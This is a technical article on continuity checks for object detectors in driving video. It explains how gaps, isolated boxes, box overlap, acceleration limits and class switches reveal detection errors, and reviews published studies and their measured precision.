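An object that newly comes into view must have come from outside the image, from beyond the sensor's range, or from behind something. Suppose a car carrying a detector and an oncoming car each travel at 50 km/h. The distance between them shrinks by 2.8 m per frame at 10 Hz. If the detector first reports the oncoming car 20 m ahead on an open road, that car was about 23 m ahead one frame earlier and 48 m ahead a second earlier, so the detector almost certainly missed it for several frames. But a car first detected at the edge of the image or at the limit of the sensor's range may have only just come into view.

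Requirement 17 is based on this reasoning. Its formula also requires the car to have been further away in the previous frame, but it doesn't check whether the car is approaching, so a car ahead that pulls away violates it too.

A child who steps out from between parked cars first becomes visible close ahead, so an alarm about late detection would be false. The distance between the first detection and the nearest hiding place helps to distinguish such cases from missed detections. At 10 Hz, a person running at 3 m/s covers 0.3 m per frame. If the detector first reports this person 2 m from the nearest parked car or image edge, the person had already been at least partly visible for about six frames.

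### Correct detections that a track-length rule removed

Wu and colleagues apply persistence to short tracks as well, and clean training data by treating any object that lasts only a few frames as false. They train a detector on a small number of labels, run it on unlabelled recordings and use its boxes as additional labels. To filter these boxes, they first link them across timesteps of 50 milliseconds with a tracker similar to SORT, which accepts a match only if the class is the same and the IoU is above 0.45. They run the tracker forwards and backwards through the recording and remove a box if its track contains fewer than six boxes in both directions.

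The rule helps on average, and Wu and colleagues report that it further improves the retrained detector's accuracy. But they show cases where it removed correct boxes. In one, oncoming cars pass so quickly that they are visible for fewer than six timesteps. Six timesteps last 0.3 seconds, and in that time two cars, each driving at 50 km/h in opposite directions, move 8.3 m relative to each other. The rule deletes the track of any car seen for less time than that, for example between two obstacles.

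In another case, a car triggers few events, and the detector finds it in one timestep but misses it in the later ones. The short track does reveal an error, but the rule removes the one correct box and leaves the misses in place.

Wu and colleagues limit the damage by ignoring the removed boxes during training. The detector gets no training signal at those locations, whereas treating them as background would teach it that they are empty. This is a sensible way to handle any violation whose cause is unknown.

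The tracker tolerates some gaps. It multiplies an unmatched track's score by 0.9 at each timestep and deletes the track once the score falls below 0.55, so a track survives five misses after a match. In one example, the detector misses an occluded pedestrian at timestep 16, and the tracker re-identifies the pedestrian at timestep 21.

### Overlap depends on the frame rate

A limit on speed implies a limit on how far a box can move between frames. If a box of width *w* and height *h* shifts sideways by *d*, with *d* less than *w*, the two positions share an area of (*w* − *d*)*h* and together cover (*w* + *d*)*h*. The height cancels:

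IoU = (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*)

For an IoU of at least *m*, *d* can be at most *w*(1 − *m*)/(1 + *m*), which is *w*/3 when *m* = 0.5.

A pedestrian 0.5 m wide who crosses in front of a stationary camera at 1.5 m/s moves 0.06 m per frame at 25 Hz, so the boxes in consecutive frames have an IoU of 0.79. At 10 Hz the pedestrian moves 0.15 m per frame and the IoU is 0.54. At 2 Hz the pedestrian moves 0.75 m, which is more than the pedestrian's width, so the boxes do not overlap. Kang and colleagues ran into this limit with driving data recorded at 2 Hz.

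Size and speed matter only through their ratio, which is the time an object takes to travel its own width. The pedestrian takes 0.33 seconds. A car 4.5 m long that crosses at 50 km/h takes 0.32 seconds, so its IoU at 10 Hz is 0.53, almost the same as the pedestrian's. Both need about 9 Hz for an IoU of 0.5. People walking away from the camera, or cars seen from behind, move less across the image, so their boxes overlap more from frame to frame.

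Boxes also change size as the camera approaches. If the distance to an object shrinks from *z* to *z* − *s* between frames and the box grows evenly around its centre, the IoU of the two boxes is ((*z* − *s*)/*z*)². For a vehicle driving at 50 km/h towards a parked car 10 m ahead, this gives 0.74 at 10 Hz and 0.09 at 2 Hz.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues present self-overlap as a test of whether the camera's frame rate is high enough, rather than as a way to find detector errors. The crossing car moves 4.2 m in three frames at 10 Hz, which leaves an overlap of 7%. It therefore violates their 10% requirement even if every box is perfect. Before using overlap to judge a detector, a developer should calculate whether correct boxes would pass at the recording's frame rate.

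### Moving cameras and predicted boxes

The camera's movement also shifts boxes. A pedestrian on the right of the six KITTI frames drifts to the right across the image. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that the pedestrian and the camera both moved left, and the camera moved faster. A program that used only the boxes would get the pedestrian's direction wrong.

Ego-motion compensation corrects this. The program takes an object's position relative to the vehicle, rotates it by the vehicle's heading, and adds the vehicle's position on a map. It then compares the object's positions on the map, where a parked car stays still however the vehicle moves. This requires the object's distance, which lidar measures directly and a single camera can only estimate. Heading errors also matter more for distant objects. If the heading error changes by 0.1 degrees between two frames, an object 50 m away seems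 to move 9 cm.

Prediction also removes most of the object's own movement. The simplest prediction assumes constant velocity, as SORT does, and adds the last step to the current position. Its error is *a*Δ*t*², where *a* is the acceleration and Δ*t* the time between frames. For a car braking at 9 m/s², the error is 9 cm at 10 Hz and 2.25 m at 2 Hz. The program should use the measured velocity instead of the direction a vehicle points, because a truck under tow can point the wrong way, as a later recall showed.

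Prediction can also widen the gap between the expected and measured positions, because it combines the errors of several measurements. If each position has an independent error of 0.1 m, the gap between a prediction from two frames and the next measurement has a standard deviation of 0.24 m. For the crossing pedestrian at 10 Hz, assuming that the box stays where it was gives a slightly smaller typical gap of 0.21 m, which combines 0.15 m of movement with 0.14 m of noise. For the crossing car, which moves 1.4 m per frame, the two-frame prediction is a large improvement. Estimating the velocity over more frames reduces the noise for both, but the prediction then responds more slowly when the object turns or brakes.

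### Noise in speed and acceleration

An error of 0.1 m is small for a road user's position. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) gives about 0.1 m as the reported accuracy of inD, a dataset of drone recordings from four German junctions. But calculating speed and acceleration from positions involves dividing the errors by a short time, which makes them larger.

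Write σ for the standard deviation of the position error. Speed is the difference between two positions divided by Δ*t*. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the speed error is √2σ/Δ*t*. Acceleration uses three positions:

*a* = (*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₃) / Δ*t*²

The middle position counts twice, so it contributes four times its variance. The total is 6σ², and the acceleration error is √6σ/Δ*t*². Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, derive the same result. For σ = 0.1 m and the pedestrian from the overlap example:

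| Frame rate | IoU of neighbouring boxes | Speed error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz | 0.79 | 3.5 m/s | 153 m/s² |
| 10 Hz | 0.54 | 1.4 m/s | 24 m/s² |
| 2 Hz | 0 | 0.3 m/s | 1 m/s² |

A higher frame rate improves overlap checks but makes acceleration checks much worse. At 10 Hz, the acceleration error is far larger than any acceleration a road user can reach. If the errors are normally distributed, an object moving at constant speed would appear to exceed a limit of 9 m/s² in about 71% of frames.

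Real position errors are usually less independent than this. If a detector places a car 10 cm too far left in every frame, the error cancels out in the differences, so the true acceleration error may be much smaller. Developers often cannot look up its size. Yao (2026) notes in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* that three large driving datasets (Argoverse 1, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open) provide no noise statistics for their positions, and estimates these statistics from the trajectories.

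The effect is nevertheless large in practice. Thiemann and colleagues studied vehicle positions from NGSIM, a US government programme that filmed motorways from tall buildings. In its first dataset, two thirds of the accelerations were beyond ±3 m/s², and one driver seemed to alternate between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. At the recording's 15 frames per second, independent position errors of only 1.3 cm would be enough to put two thirds of accelerations beyond that limit. In two later datasets, about 10% were beyond it. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) cites several other studies that found implausible accelerations in unsmoothed trajectories. *SevDiff* (2026) found 376 isolated speed spikes in drone recordings of a Chinese expressway, with implied accelerations of up to 53.1 m/s².

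A check can also flag good data because its formula differs from the one used to produce the data. In the *SevDiff* data, 49.4% of entries initially failed a test of whether speed and acceleration agreed. The test computed acceleration from the current and next frames, whereas the dataset's creators had used the previous and next frames. When the test used the creators' formula, the typical disagreement fell from 0.997 to 0.134 m/s², and the researchers concluded that the data had been clean.

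Traffic researchers deal with noise by smoothing. Thiemann and colleagues average each value with its neighbours, with weights that decay over 0.5 seconds for positions, 1 second for speeds and 4 seconds for accelerations. *HERMES* (2026) fits a polynomial to short stretches of the trajectory and calculates speed and acceleration from the curve. These methods suit researchers who want to know how the vehicles moved, but smoothing also flattens the jumps that a check for detector errors should find. It flattens real emergency manoeuvres too. A car braking at 9 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 1.5 seconds, and the 4-second average would show a peak deceleration of only about 1.7 m/s².

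A simpler option is to use different time steps for different checks, testing overlap between neighbouring frames but computing acceleration from positions half a second apart. At 10 Hz, the longer step cuts the acceleration error from 24 to 1 m/s². Thiemann and colleagues mention longer steps as a faster but somewhat worse alternative to their smoothing.

A cap on the distance an object may move between frames is enough to catch "teleporting" objects without using acceleration, provided that the cap includes an allowance for noise. At 10 Hz, a pedestrian with a maximum speed of 3 m/s can move 0.3 m per frame. Adding three standard deviations of the difference between two measured positions, or 0.42 m, gives a cap of 0.72 m. This is loose enough to tolerate most noise but still catches a track that jumps from one side of the road to the other.

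### How hard road users accelerate

Acceleration limits for vehicles have a clear physical basis, because friction limits how hard the tyres can push against the road. *Massive Trajectory Matching and Construction from Aerial Videos* (2022) cites ±9 m/s² as the physical limit and gives ±3 m/s² as the comfortable range. *HERMES* also uses 9 m/s² to exclude implausible vehicle data, and 4 m/s² for pedestrians.

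Ordinary driving stays well within the vehicle limit. *Highway traffic data* (2019) reports extremes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took the largest values from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, following a standard for the behaviour that automated vehicles should expect from others:

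| Road users | Largest forward acceleration | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on motorways | 5.6 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |
| Vehicles in a line of traffic on campus | 2.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Cyclists crossing the road on campus | 2.4 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| Pedestrians crossing the road on campus | 6.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

The pedestrian value of 6.5 m/s² is suspicious. Someone who accelerated at that rate would be sprinting after one second, and the cars on the same campus reached less than half that acceleration. Certad and colleagues use the largest value among 1,464 crossings, so a single position error or one person on an electric scooter could have set it. Their samples elsewhere are much smaller, with two or three pedestrians in the scenarios where people walk along the road.

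Other measurements are far lower. *Microscopic Pedestrian Flow Characteristics* (2016) reports an average acceleration of 0.68 m/s² and a maximum of 1.44 m/s² for people crossing a road. Its table labels both figures as averages, so individuals probably exceeded them. For cyclists, *Enhancing Car-Following Models with Bike Dynamics for Improved Traffic Simulation* (2025) gives median accelerations of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.51 m/s² for slow, medium and fast riders, but these describe normal riding and can't be used as limits.

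Tight limits flag the road users who are most important to detect. *HERMES* excludes pedestrians who move faster than 3 m/s, a jogging pace, but the fastest crossing pedestrian in the data of Certad and colleagues reached 8.2 m/s. A child who runs into the road may well exceed 3 m/s, and a monitor that discarded the detection as an error would be dangerous. A continuity check should therefore set its limits near what is physically possible, even though it will then miss smaller errors.

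The right limit also depends on the object's class, so a wrong class can cause a motion violation. If a detector labels a scooter rider moving at 8 m/s as a pedestrian, the position and speed may be correct and only the label wrong.

### Stable objects and unclear categories

Of the three relations, the assumption that an object keeps its class has the strongest physical basis, since a car does not become a bus. A cyclist who gets off and walks does change class, but the change takes a second or more and rarely reverses at once. The KITTI cyclist's one-frame change to "pedestrian" must be an error, because nobody can dismount and remount in 0.08 seconds. A check that flags only class changes that reverse within a second would catch this error without flagging people who dismount. It would miss errors where the detector switches from the right class to a wrong one and stays there.

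Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest another relaxation, requiring the right class in at least 4 out of 5 frames. The cyclist's detections fail this too. The wide box around the rider is classified as "cyclist" in only three of the first five frames, because it has the wrong class in one and is missing in another.

Many class switches happen because the categories overlap. A person pushing a bicycle fits "pedestrian" and "cyclist" about equally well, and a pickup with a covered bed could be a car or a lorry. If a detector gives two classes scores of 0.48 and 0.47, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order and change the label. The stable-class relation counts this as a violation, just as it does a confident switch from car to pedestrian. A developer can ignore switches between classes with nearly equal scores, or merge classes that the rest of the vehicle treats alike. Certad and colleagues,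 for instance, put cars, vans and buses into one group.

Missing categories can cause stable errors, which a class check does not find. Gen1, one of the two datasets that Wu and colleagues use, has labels for cars and pedestrians but none for two-wheelers. Their detector classifies many two-wheelers as pedestrians, and these detections count as false. The other dataset labels two-wheelers and does not have this problem.

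### Assumptions and the parameters that absorb their exceptions

| Assumption | Why it should hold | Exceptions | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object detected before and after a frame is visible in that frame | Objects persist, and full occlusion usually lasts several frames | Thin or fast occluders, image edges, few lidar points, stationary objects in event cameras | Longest gap to flag, width of the border strip, maximum distance |
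| No object first appears close ahead in open space | It must travel there from an edge or a hiding place | People who step out from behind parked cars or walls | Minimum distance from the nearest edge or occluder |
| A real object stays in view for several frames | Most road users cross the sensor's view slowly | Fast oncoming cars, narrow views between obstacles | Minimum track length, in seconds |
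| Boxes in neighbouring frames overlap | Speed is limited | Low frame rates, narrow or fast objects, camera movement | Minimum IoU, calculated for the frame rate |
| An object stays close to its predicted position | Acceleration is limited | Position noise, errors in ego-motion, sudden turns | Allowance in metres, number of frames used to estimate velocity |
| Acceleration stays below a limit | Tyre friction and muscle strength are limited | Position noise, wrong class | Limit for each class, time step between positions |
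| An object keeps its class | Its kind does not change | Dismounting cyclists, overlapping categories | Time allowed for a reversal, minimum score difference, merged classes |

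## Checks run on unlabelled recordings

A continuity check on a recording produces a list of alarms. Someone can look at the frames to see which alarms are real errors. If people have already labelled the recording, the developer can hide the labels from the check and compare them with the alarms afterwards. Both methods measure precision, the share of alarms that are real errors. Reviewing only the alarms cannot measure recall, the share of all errors that the check finds, because the list leaves out errors that raised no alarm.

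Most of the experiments below used detectors from 2015 to 2017, such as SSD and Faster R-CNN, so the percentages are out of date. The causes of false alarms, such as occlusion and wrong links, depend much less on the detector.

### Tracks without a detection

Ramanagopal and colleagues check a detector against a tracker that follows patches of the image. Detectors often lose a car between two nearly identical frames, but the tracker can usually keep following the same patch. In each frame, the tracker estimates a box for each object it has been following. A program pairs these boxes with the detector's boxes, accepting only pairs with an IoU of at least 0.5, and treats every unmatched tracker box as a suspected miss.

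For the example car, the tracker would carry the box from frame 1 into frame 2, where no detection matches it. The check doesn't need frame 3, but it relies on the tracker to determine when a car has really gone.

The check is only for missed cars. Ramanagopal and colleagues reason that test drivers already notice false detections, because the vehicle stops or swerves for no reason, and that detectors at the time produced far more misses than false detections.

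Many suspected misses are tracker mistakes. The tracker may keep a second box on a car that the detector has found, or its box may fit so loosely that the IoU with a correct detection falls below 0.5. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is used to filter out these mistakes. Its input is 12 numbers about each suspected miss, including the box's position and size, the length of the track, and how many detections and other tracks overlap the box. The overlap and confidence of the other tracks mattered most, which makes sense if duplicate boxes are a common mistake.

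The filter has to learn from labelled examples, which came from a video game. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the detectors on still images from the game, and the tracker and filter on 12 driving sequences. They tested the system on 92 other sequences from the game and on KITTI, whose labels they used only for scoring.

### How many suspected misses were real

The table gives average precision, which measures how well a ranking places real errors ahead of false alarms. A perfect ranking scores 1. Without the filter, the suspected misses are unranked, so the figure is roughly the share of them that are real.

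| Detector | KITTI, unfiltered | KITTI, filtered | Game, unfiltered | Game, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors, and its unfiltered list was also the most reliable, so the filter had less to remove. The game is harder than KITTI because it contains many small and heavily occluded cars, which the KITTI evaluation ignores.

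The KITTI figures are probably due in part to the detectors' weakness. All three had learned to detect cars from game images alone, and even RRC's average precision on KITTI was only 0.68. They missed so many cars that a suspected miss had a good chance of being real.

The figures also cover only the suspected misses. They leave out any car the tracker never followed, so 0.94 does not mean that the system found 94% of the missed cars.

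As a second test, Ramanagopal and colleagues added the flagged boxes to each detector's output and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It rose from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC. For this test they accepted boxes with an IoU above 0.5 instead of 0.7, because tracked boxes fit less tightly.

Ramanagopal and colleagues also ran their system on unlabelled recordings from Oxford. With the RRC detector, it flagged 6,272 misses in overcast weather and 5,798 in about the same number of sunny images. A map of the results showed several junctions with about twice as many flagged misses per frame as similar junctions. A company could use such a map to decide where to test more. However, the tracker is weak in crowded scenes with crossing paths, according to Ramanagopal and colleagues, so a busy junction might stand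 out because of false alarms.

### Identifiers, attributes and a time window

Kang and colleagues wanted developers to be able to write checks in a few lines of code. Their model assertions are functions that read a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious a suspected error is. For continuity checks, the developer provides three things, and a library called OMG generates the assertions:

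- Id, a function that returns an identifier for each detection
- Attrs, a function that returns the properties that should stay the same for that identifier
- T, a length of time in seconds

The program cannot rely on number plates to identify cars in traffic camera footage, so it gives each new box an identifier and keeps it while the box persists. Attrs returns the object's class, which the stable-class relation requires to stay the same. By default, an object may make only one change, either appearing or disappearing, in any window of T seconds. The example car disappears in frame 2 and reappears in frame 3, so it makes two changes and triggers the flicker assertion. A detection that appears briefly and then vanishes triggers the appear assertion. A car that drives into view and stays makes only one change, so it passes.

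Kang and colleagues ran SSD on video of a street at night and inspected 50 random alarms from each assertion. The detector had made an error in 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of the appear alarms. The other two flicker alarms and six appear alarms came from wrong identifiers. Counting identifier errors, both figures rise to 100%, so no alarm was caused by a correctly linked object that had really been hidden or left the view.

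This result is better than the exceptions in the previous section would suggest, but it comes from a single scene. With 50 alarms per check, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 87% to 99% for flicker and 76% to 94% for appear. These figures also don't measure recall, and a check could miss thousands of errors and still have the same precision.

### Testing the tracker by reversing the video

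Identifier errors are worth finding separately because retraining the detector will not fix them. One metamorphic test runs the tracker backwards through the recording, using the same detections. The tracker should group the boxes into the same tracks in both directions. If the tracks differ, at least one of the two results is wrong.

The comparison has to allow for the start of each track. A tracker such as SORT outputs a new object only after a probationary period, so the forward run omits the first boxes of a track and the backward run omits the last ones. The test also can't detect a mistake the tracker makes in both directions. For example, if two people cross while the detector misses both, the tracker could swap their identities in both runs.

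### Errors with high confidence scores

Many monitoring methods flag detections with low or borderline scores, so they miss cases where the detector is confident and wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore collected the ten highest-confidence errors for each assertion they used on the street video. Some reached the 94th percentile of all the detector's scores.

A missing box has no confidence score, so each flicker error was given the average score of the boxes before and after the gap. A high-confidence miss is therefore one where the detector was confident about the object on both sides of the gap. These misses are the easiest for a continuity check to find, and they would not appear in a list of uncertain detections.

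### Isolated detections and gaps

A detection with no counterpart in the neighbouring frames is commonly either a false positive or a real object that the detector missed in those frames. Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, measured how often such detections are false positives.

Researchers ran one Faster R-CNN detector for faces on television comedies, a film and YouTube videos, and another for pedestrians on dashcam and walking videos. They kept only detections with scores above 0.8. For each one, a program searched up to five frames in either direction for the most similar-looking image region. If no detection in the adjacent frames overlapped this region with an IoU of at least 0.2, the original detection counted as isolated. The search follows the object's appearance, so it works even where the detector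 produced no boxes.

In a sample of 511 isolated face detections, 453 were false, 16 were real faces and 42 were ambiguous, for instance because the head was turned far away. Many of the false detections were of hands, ears or chests. Of 328 isolated pedestrian detections, 244 were false, 21 were ambiguous and 63, just under a fifth, were real people. Jin and colleagues also checked 234 isolated detections against the film's existing face labels and confirmed that 187 were false.

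If the detector finds a real face in only one frame, it probably missed the face in the neighbouring frames, so the alarm is still useful to someone inspecting the recording. But a program that deletes isolated boxes would remove the correct detection, as with the event-camera car.

Jin and colleagues inspected 300 random frames with face gaps and 300 with pedestrian gaps. About 94% of the face gaps and 83% of the pedestrian gaps were real misses. For both, filling a gap was safer than deleting an isolated box, because a gap has detections before and after it as evidence and an isolated box has no other detections to support it.

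Jin and colleagues claim that isolated detections are usually false, but they stress that they do not claim most false detections are isolated. For example, a detector that mistakes a poster for a person in every frame produces false detections that are never isolated.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Running a second check that works differently can help estimate how many errors the first overlooks. Ramanagopal and colleagues compared detections from the vehicle's two cameras. Their program calculates how far each object shifts between the left and right images, moves the right camera's detections into the left image, and flags those that match no detection there. On the KITTI dataset with the RRC detector, the temporal check flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo check 1,509, but only 493 were flagged by both. Together they flagged 2,351 misses, and the temporal check found 57% of these.

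If the two checks were independent and all their alarms correct, the detector would have about 1,335 × 1,509 / 493 = 4,086 misses in total, and more than 40% of them would be on neither list. Neither condition really holds. False alarms and loosely fitting boxes make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. But the checks can only flag a car that the detector finds in an earlier frame or in the other camera, so cars it never finds are missing from both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

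Kang and colleagues measured recall directly in a small test on human labels. They paid a commercial service to label 1,000 random frames of the street video and checked all 469 boxes by hand. The boxes were in the right places, but 32 had the wrong class. An assertion that the same object must have the same class in different frames caught 4 of the 32. This assertion misses consistent errors, such as an annotator labelling the same van a car in every frame. Some objects may also have appeared in only one of the randomly chosen frames, leaving no second label to compare.

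### Learning what is plausible

The checks so far detect gaps, isolated boxes or changes of class. A track can have none of these and still be wrong, for example if a lorry's box keeps changing size. A developer could set a limit on size changes, but would have to choose a separate limit for every class and property. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) instead use existing labels to learn which values are normal.

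Their tool, Fixy, works on three-dimensional boxes from lidar. The developer writes short functions that calculate properties such as a box's volume or an object's speed between two frames. Fixy estimates from labelled recordings how common each value is for each class. It then scores a new track by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. In their example, a detector reports a truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³ and a speed of 2 m/s. If the three values have likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

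(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A score closer to zero means a more plausible track. Fixy reverses the ranking to find detector errors, so that the least plausible tracks come first.

The test on detector errors used five scenes from a driving dataset published by Lyft. Kang and colleagues first removed every error found by three of the older assertions, including flicker and appear. Of the top ten suspect tracks remaining in each scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when they picked detections with borderline confidence scores. Many of these tracks had no gaps and were longer than two detections, so neither flicker nor appear could have flagged them. Some had confidence scores as high as 95%.

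Fixy can also find objects that human annotators missed by looking for plausible detector tracks that match no human label. A consistent detector output then counts as evidence against the human labels. In one 15-second scene that Kang and colleagues audited completely, annotators had missed 24 objects, and 18 of them were among Fixy's top ten candidates per class. One missed object was a motorcycle close to the vehicle, visible for less than a second, which the company's own first audit had also missed.

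In the Lyft data, 69% of Fixy's top ten suspects were real labelling errors. For the 2020 consistency assertion, the figure was 32% with suspects in random order and 39% with suspects sorted by the detector's confidence. On an internal dataset, the older assertion sorted by confidence scored 71%, close to Fixy's 76%. The detector used on that dataset was trained on audited labels, and Kang and colleagues say its predictions were better calibrated. Some of Fixy's advantage on the Lyft data may therefore come from compensating for a poorly calibrated detector.

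Like tight acceleration limits, learned limits can flag real but unusual objects, such as a very long lorry.

### Retraining on corrected output

OMG can also suggest corrections. It proposes the object's most common class for a class switch, and the developer can supply a rule for filling a gap, such as averaging the boxes in the neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues used these corrections, without any human labels, to retrain SSD on 750 frames with flicker and 250 random frames. Its mean average precision, which averages the detection score over all classes, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 on video from a different day.

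The gain is large, but some of it may not come from the corrections. SSD had been trained on still photographs, and it may have improved simply by training on images from the street where it was tested. Kang and colleagues compare the retrained detector only with the original.

To separate these effects, Jin and colleagues ran controls in which they retrained their detectors in several ways and tested them on standard benchmarks. For pedestrians, they measured the share the detector missed, averaged over several rates of false detections. For faces, the table shows average precision on the benchmark's easy images.

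| Training | Pedestrians missed | Average precision for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 23.83% | 0.907 |
| Longer training on the original labels | 22.4% | 0.910 |
| Added video, all confident detections treated as correct | Slightly below original | 0.829 |
| Added video, isolated detections treated as background | 18.78% | 0.909 |
| Added video, gaps filled | 19.44% | 0.921 |
| Both corrections | 18.72% | 0.921 |

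More training and more video explain only a small part of the improvement for pedestrians. For faces, training on the uncorrected video made the detector much worse. Treating the isolated detections as background undid this damage but did no better than longer training. Only filling the gaps improved on the results of longer training.

The method slightly reduced the accuracy of one detector, RetinaNet, a newer face detector at the time. RetinaNet's training gives extra weight to examples that the detector gets wrong, and Jin and colleagues suspect that this magnifies the effect of the few wrong corrections. Retraining also did not consistently improve results on a second face benchmark with a different style of image.

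Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that training normally treats every unlabelled region as background. If a program labels one missed car in a frame but overlooks a second, the detector learns that the second car is background. Wu and colleagues avoided a similar problem by ignoring uncertain regions during training.

### Choosing frames for people to label

A more cautious approach uses violations only to choose which frames people should label. Zolfaghari Bengar, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos*, track each detection up to three frames forwards and backwards. Where a tracked box has no matching detection, they add a candidate for a missed object. A program then decides which detections and candidates are real by finding the combination with the lowest total penalty. Each box on which it contradicts the detector adds 1, as does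 each link between a box judged real and one judged unreal.

For the example car, the candidate in frame 2 is linked to the detections in frames 1 and 3. The possible explanations cost:

| Explanation | Contradictions of the detector | Conflicting links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real car, missed in frame 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No car in any frame | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A car in frames 1 and 3 only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

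The method chooses the simplest explanation for inconsistent detections, which is a missed car if one is detected in frames 1 and 3 but not in frame 2, and a false detection if one is detected only in frame 2. In simple cases like these, the method amounts to a majority vote, so it would also classify a window reflection detected in frames 1 and 3 as a real car.

A wrong decision does little harm here, because a person labels the frame anyway. On artificial driving videos, labelling 12% of the frames gave a detector with a mean average precision of 0.599, compared with 0.628 for labelling all of them. On real videos of cars, bicycles and motorcycles, labelling 10% gave 0.830, compared with 0.839.

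The advantage over simpler methods was small. On the artificial videos, the method reached 0.599, compared with 0.597 for choosing frames where the detector was uncertain and 0.578 for a random choice that avoided neighbouring frames. Choosing frames by their true number of false detections, which requires the labels, gave only 0.607. Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues take the narrow gap between 0.599 and 0.607 as a sign that their error estimates are good, but the uncertainty method came almost as close without estimating errors over time. The results on real videos give somewhat better support, with 0.830 against 0.821 for both uncertainty and random choice.

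Kang and colleagues used assertions for the same purpose on the street video. After each round of labelling and retraining, their algorithm picked more of the frames flagged by the assertions whose alarms had decreased most. It needed 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty-based selection to reach a mean average precision of 62%. They ran each trial only twice because labels were expensive. The algorithm assumes that fewer alarms mean a more accurate detector, which is plausible when people supply correct labels between rounds but is not true in general.

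### Alarm precision with newer detectors

A better detector can make the same check less precise. Suppose hidden objects and wrong links cause 10 false alarms in a recording, whichever detector is used. If the detector also flickers 90 times, 90% of the alarms are real, but if a newer one flickers only 10 times, this falls to 50%. In the tests of Ramanagopal and colleagues, however, precision rose with the better detectors. One likely reason is that better detectors also report fewer nonexistent objects, so the tracker follows fewer of them. A developer who changes the detector should therefore inspect a new sample of alarms instead of relying on the old percentage.

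Taherin and colleagues still include a rule for flicker in their 2026 system, because one missed frame can grow into a longer gap. Without the rule, the system may delete an object after a miss and treat it as new when the detector finds it again. If new objects need several detections before they appear in the output, the object stays missing for all of those frames. A check run on such output will therefore find a gap longer than the detector's actual failure.

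*Action Forcing* (2026) uses a continuity check to test the video instead of the detector. AI models that generate driving scenes sometimes make a vehicle appear on empty road. The check flags a vehicle that appears where the ground has been empty for a full second and then stays. The researchers tried it with three detectors on 15 generated videos with confirmed cases and 22 without. One of the detectors, RetinaNet, found one fewer case than another because the video it missed fell exactly on the decision threshold.

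The check flagged none of 32 scenes of real footage. This suggests the detector rarely misses a car for a whole second and then finds it in the middle of the road. With only 32 scenes, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

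## Measurements on labelled video

Kang and colleagues inspected 50 flicker alarms and found that nearly all were real errors, but this result does not show how often a detector flickers. Measuring that frequency requires video in which people have drawn a box around every object and given each object the same identity in every frame. A program can then count the objects that are present in two frames but that the detector finds in only one.

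### Pairwise consistency

In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Caleb Tung and colleagues turn this count into a score. Suppose *n* labelled objects are present in both frames. The detector finds *m*₁ of them only in the first frame and *m*₂ only in the second. The pairwise consistency is then

(*n* − *m*₁ − *m*₂) / *n*

In the paper's example, the first frame contains objects A, B and C, and the second contains D, A and B. The detector finds A in both frames but B only in the first, so the score is (2 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. C and D do not count, so objects that enter or leave cannot lower the score. A video's score is the average over all pairs of neighbouring frames.

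Measuring consistency requires labels with identities as well as boxes. Tung and colleagues show two frames of four people, taken 0.03 seconds apart. Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, misses a woman in the first frame and a man in the second. It finds three of the four people in each frame, so its accuracy is the same. Without identities, we could not tell that two of the four people changed between detected and missed, which gives a consistency of 0.5.

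On eleven videos from the MOT Challenge, a benchmark for trackers, the consistency of Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% at a confidence threshold of 0.7. At the low end, the detection of about one object in six appeared or vanished between neighbouring frames although the object was present in both. The two R-CNN detectors were more consistent and more accurate than the other two.

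Some of these changes may not be detector errors. If annotators keep a box on a person who is briefly hidden, a detector that correctly stops reporting the person loses points.

Tung and colleagues expected noise and blur in the images to cause many of the misses, so they tried altering the images before detection. The best combination was lossy compression in the WEBP format together with a filter that sharpens edges. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

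| Detector | Gain in consistency | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| RetinaNet | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Faster R-CNN gained the most consistency and the least accuracy, so the size of one gain is a poor predictor of the other. Brightening the images made all four detectors more consistent and three of them less accurate, but no change exceeded 0.7 points. Smoothing away noise raised the accuracy of the two R-CNN detectors by more than 2 points, while their consistency stayed the same or fell slightly.

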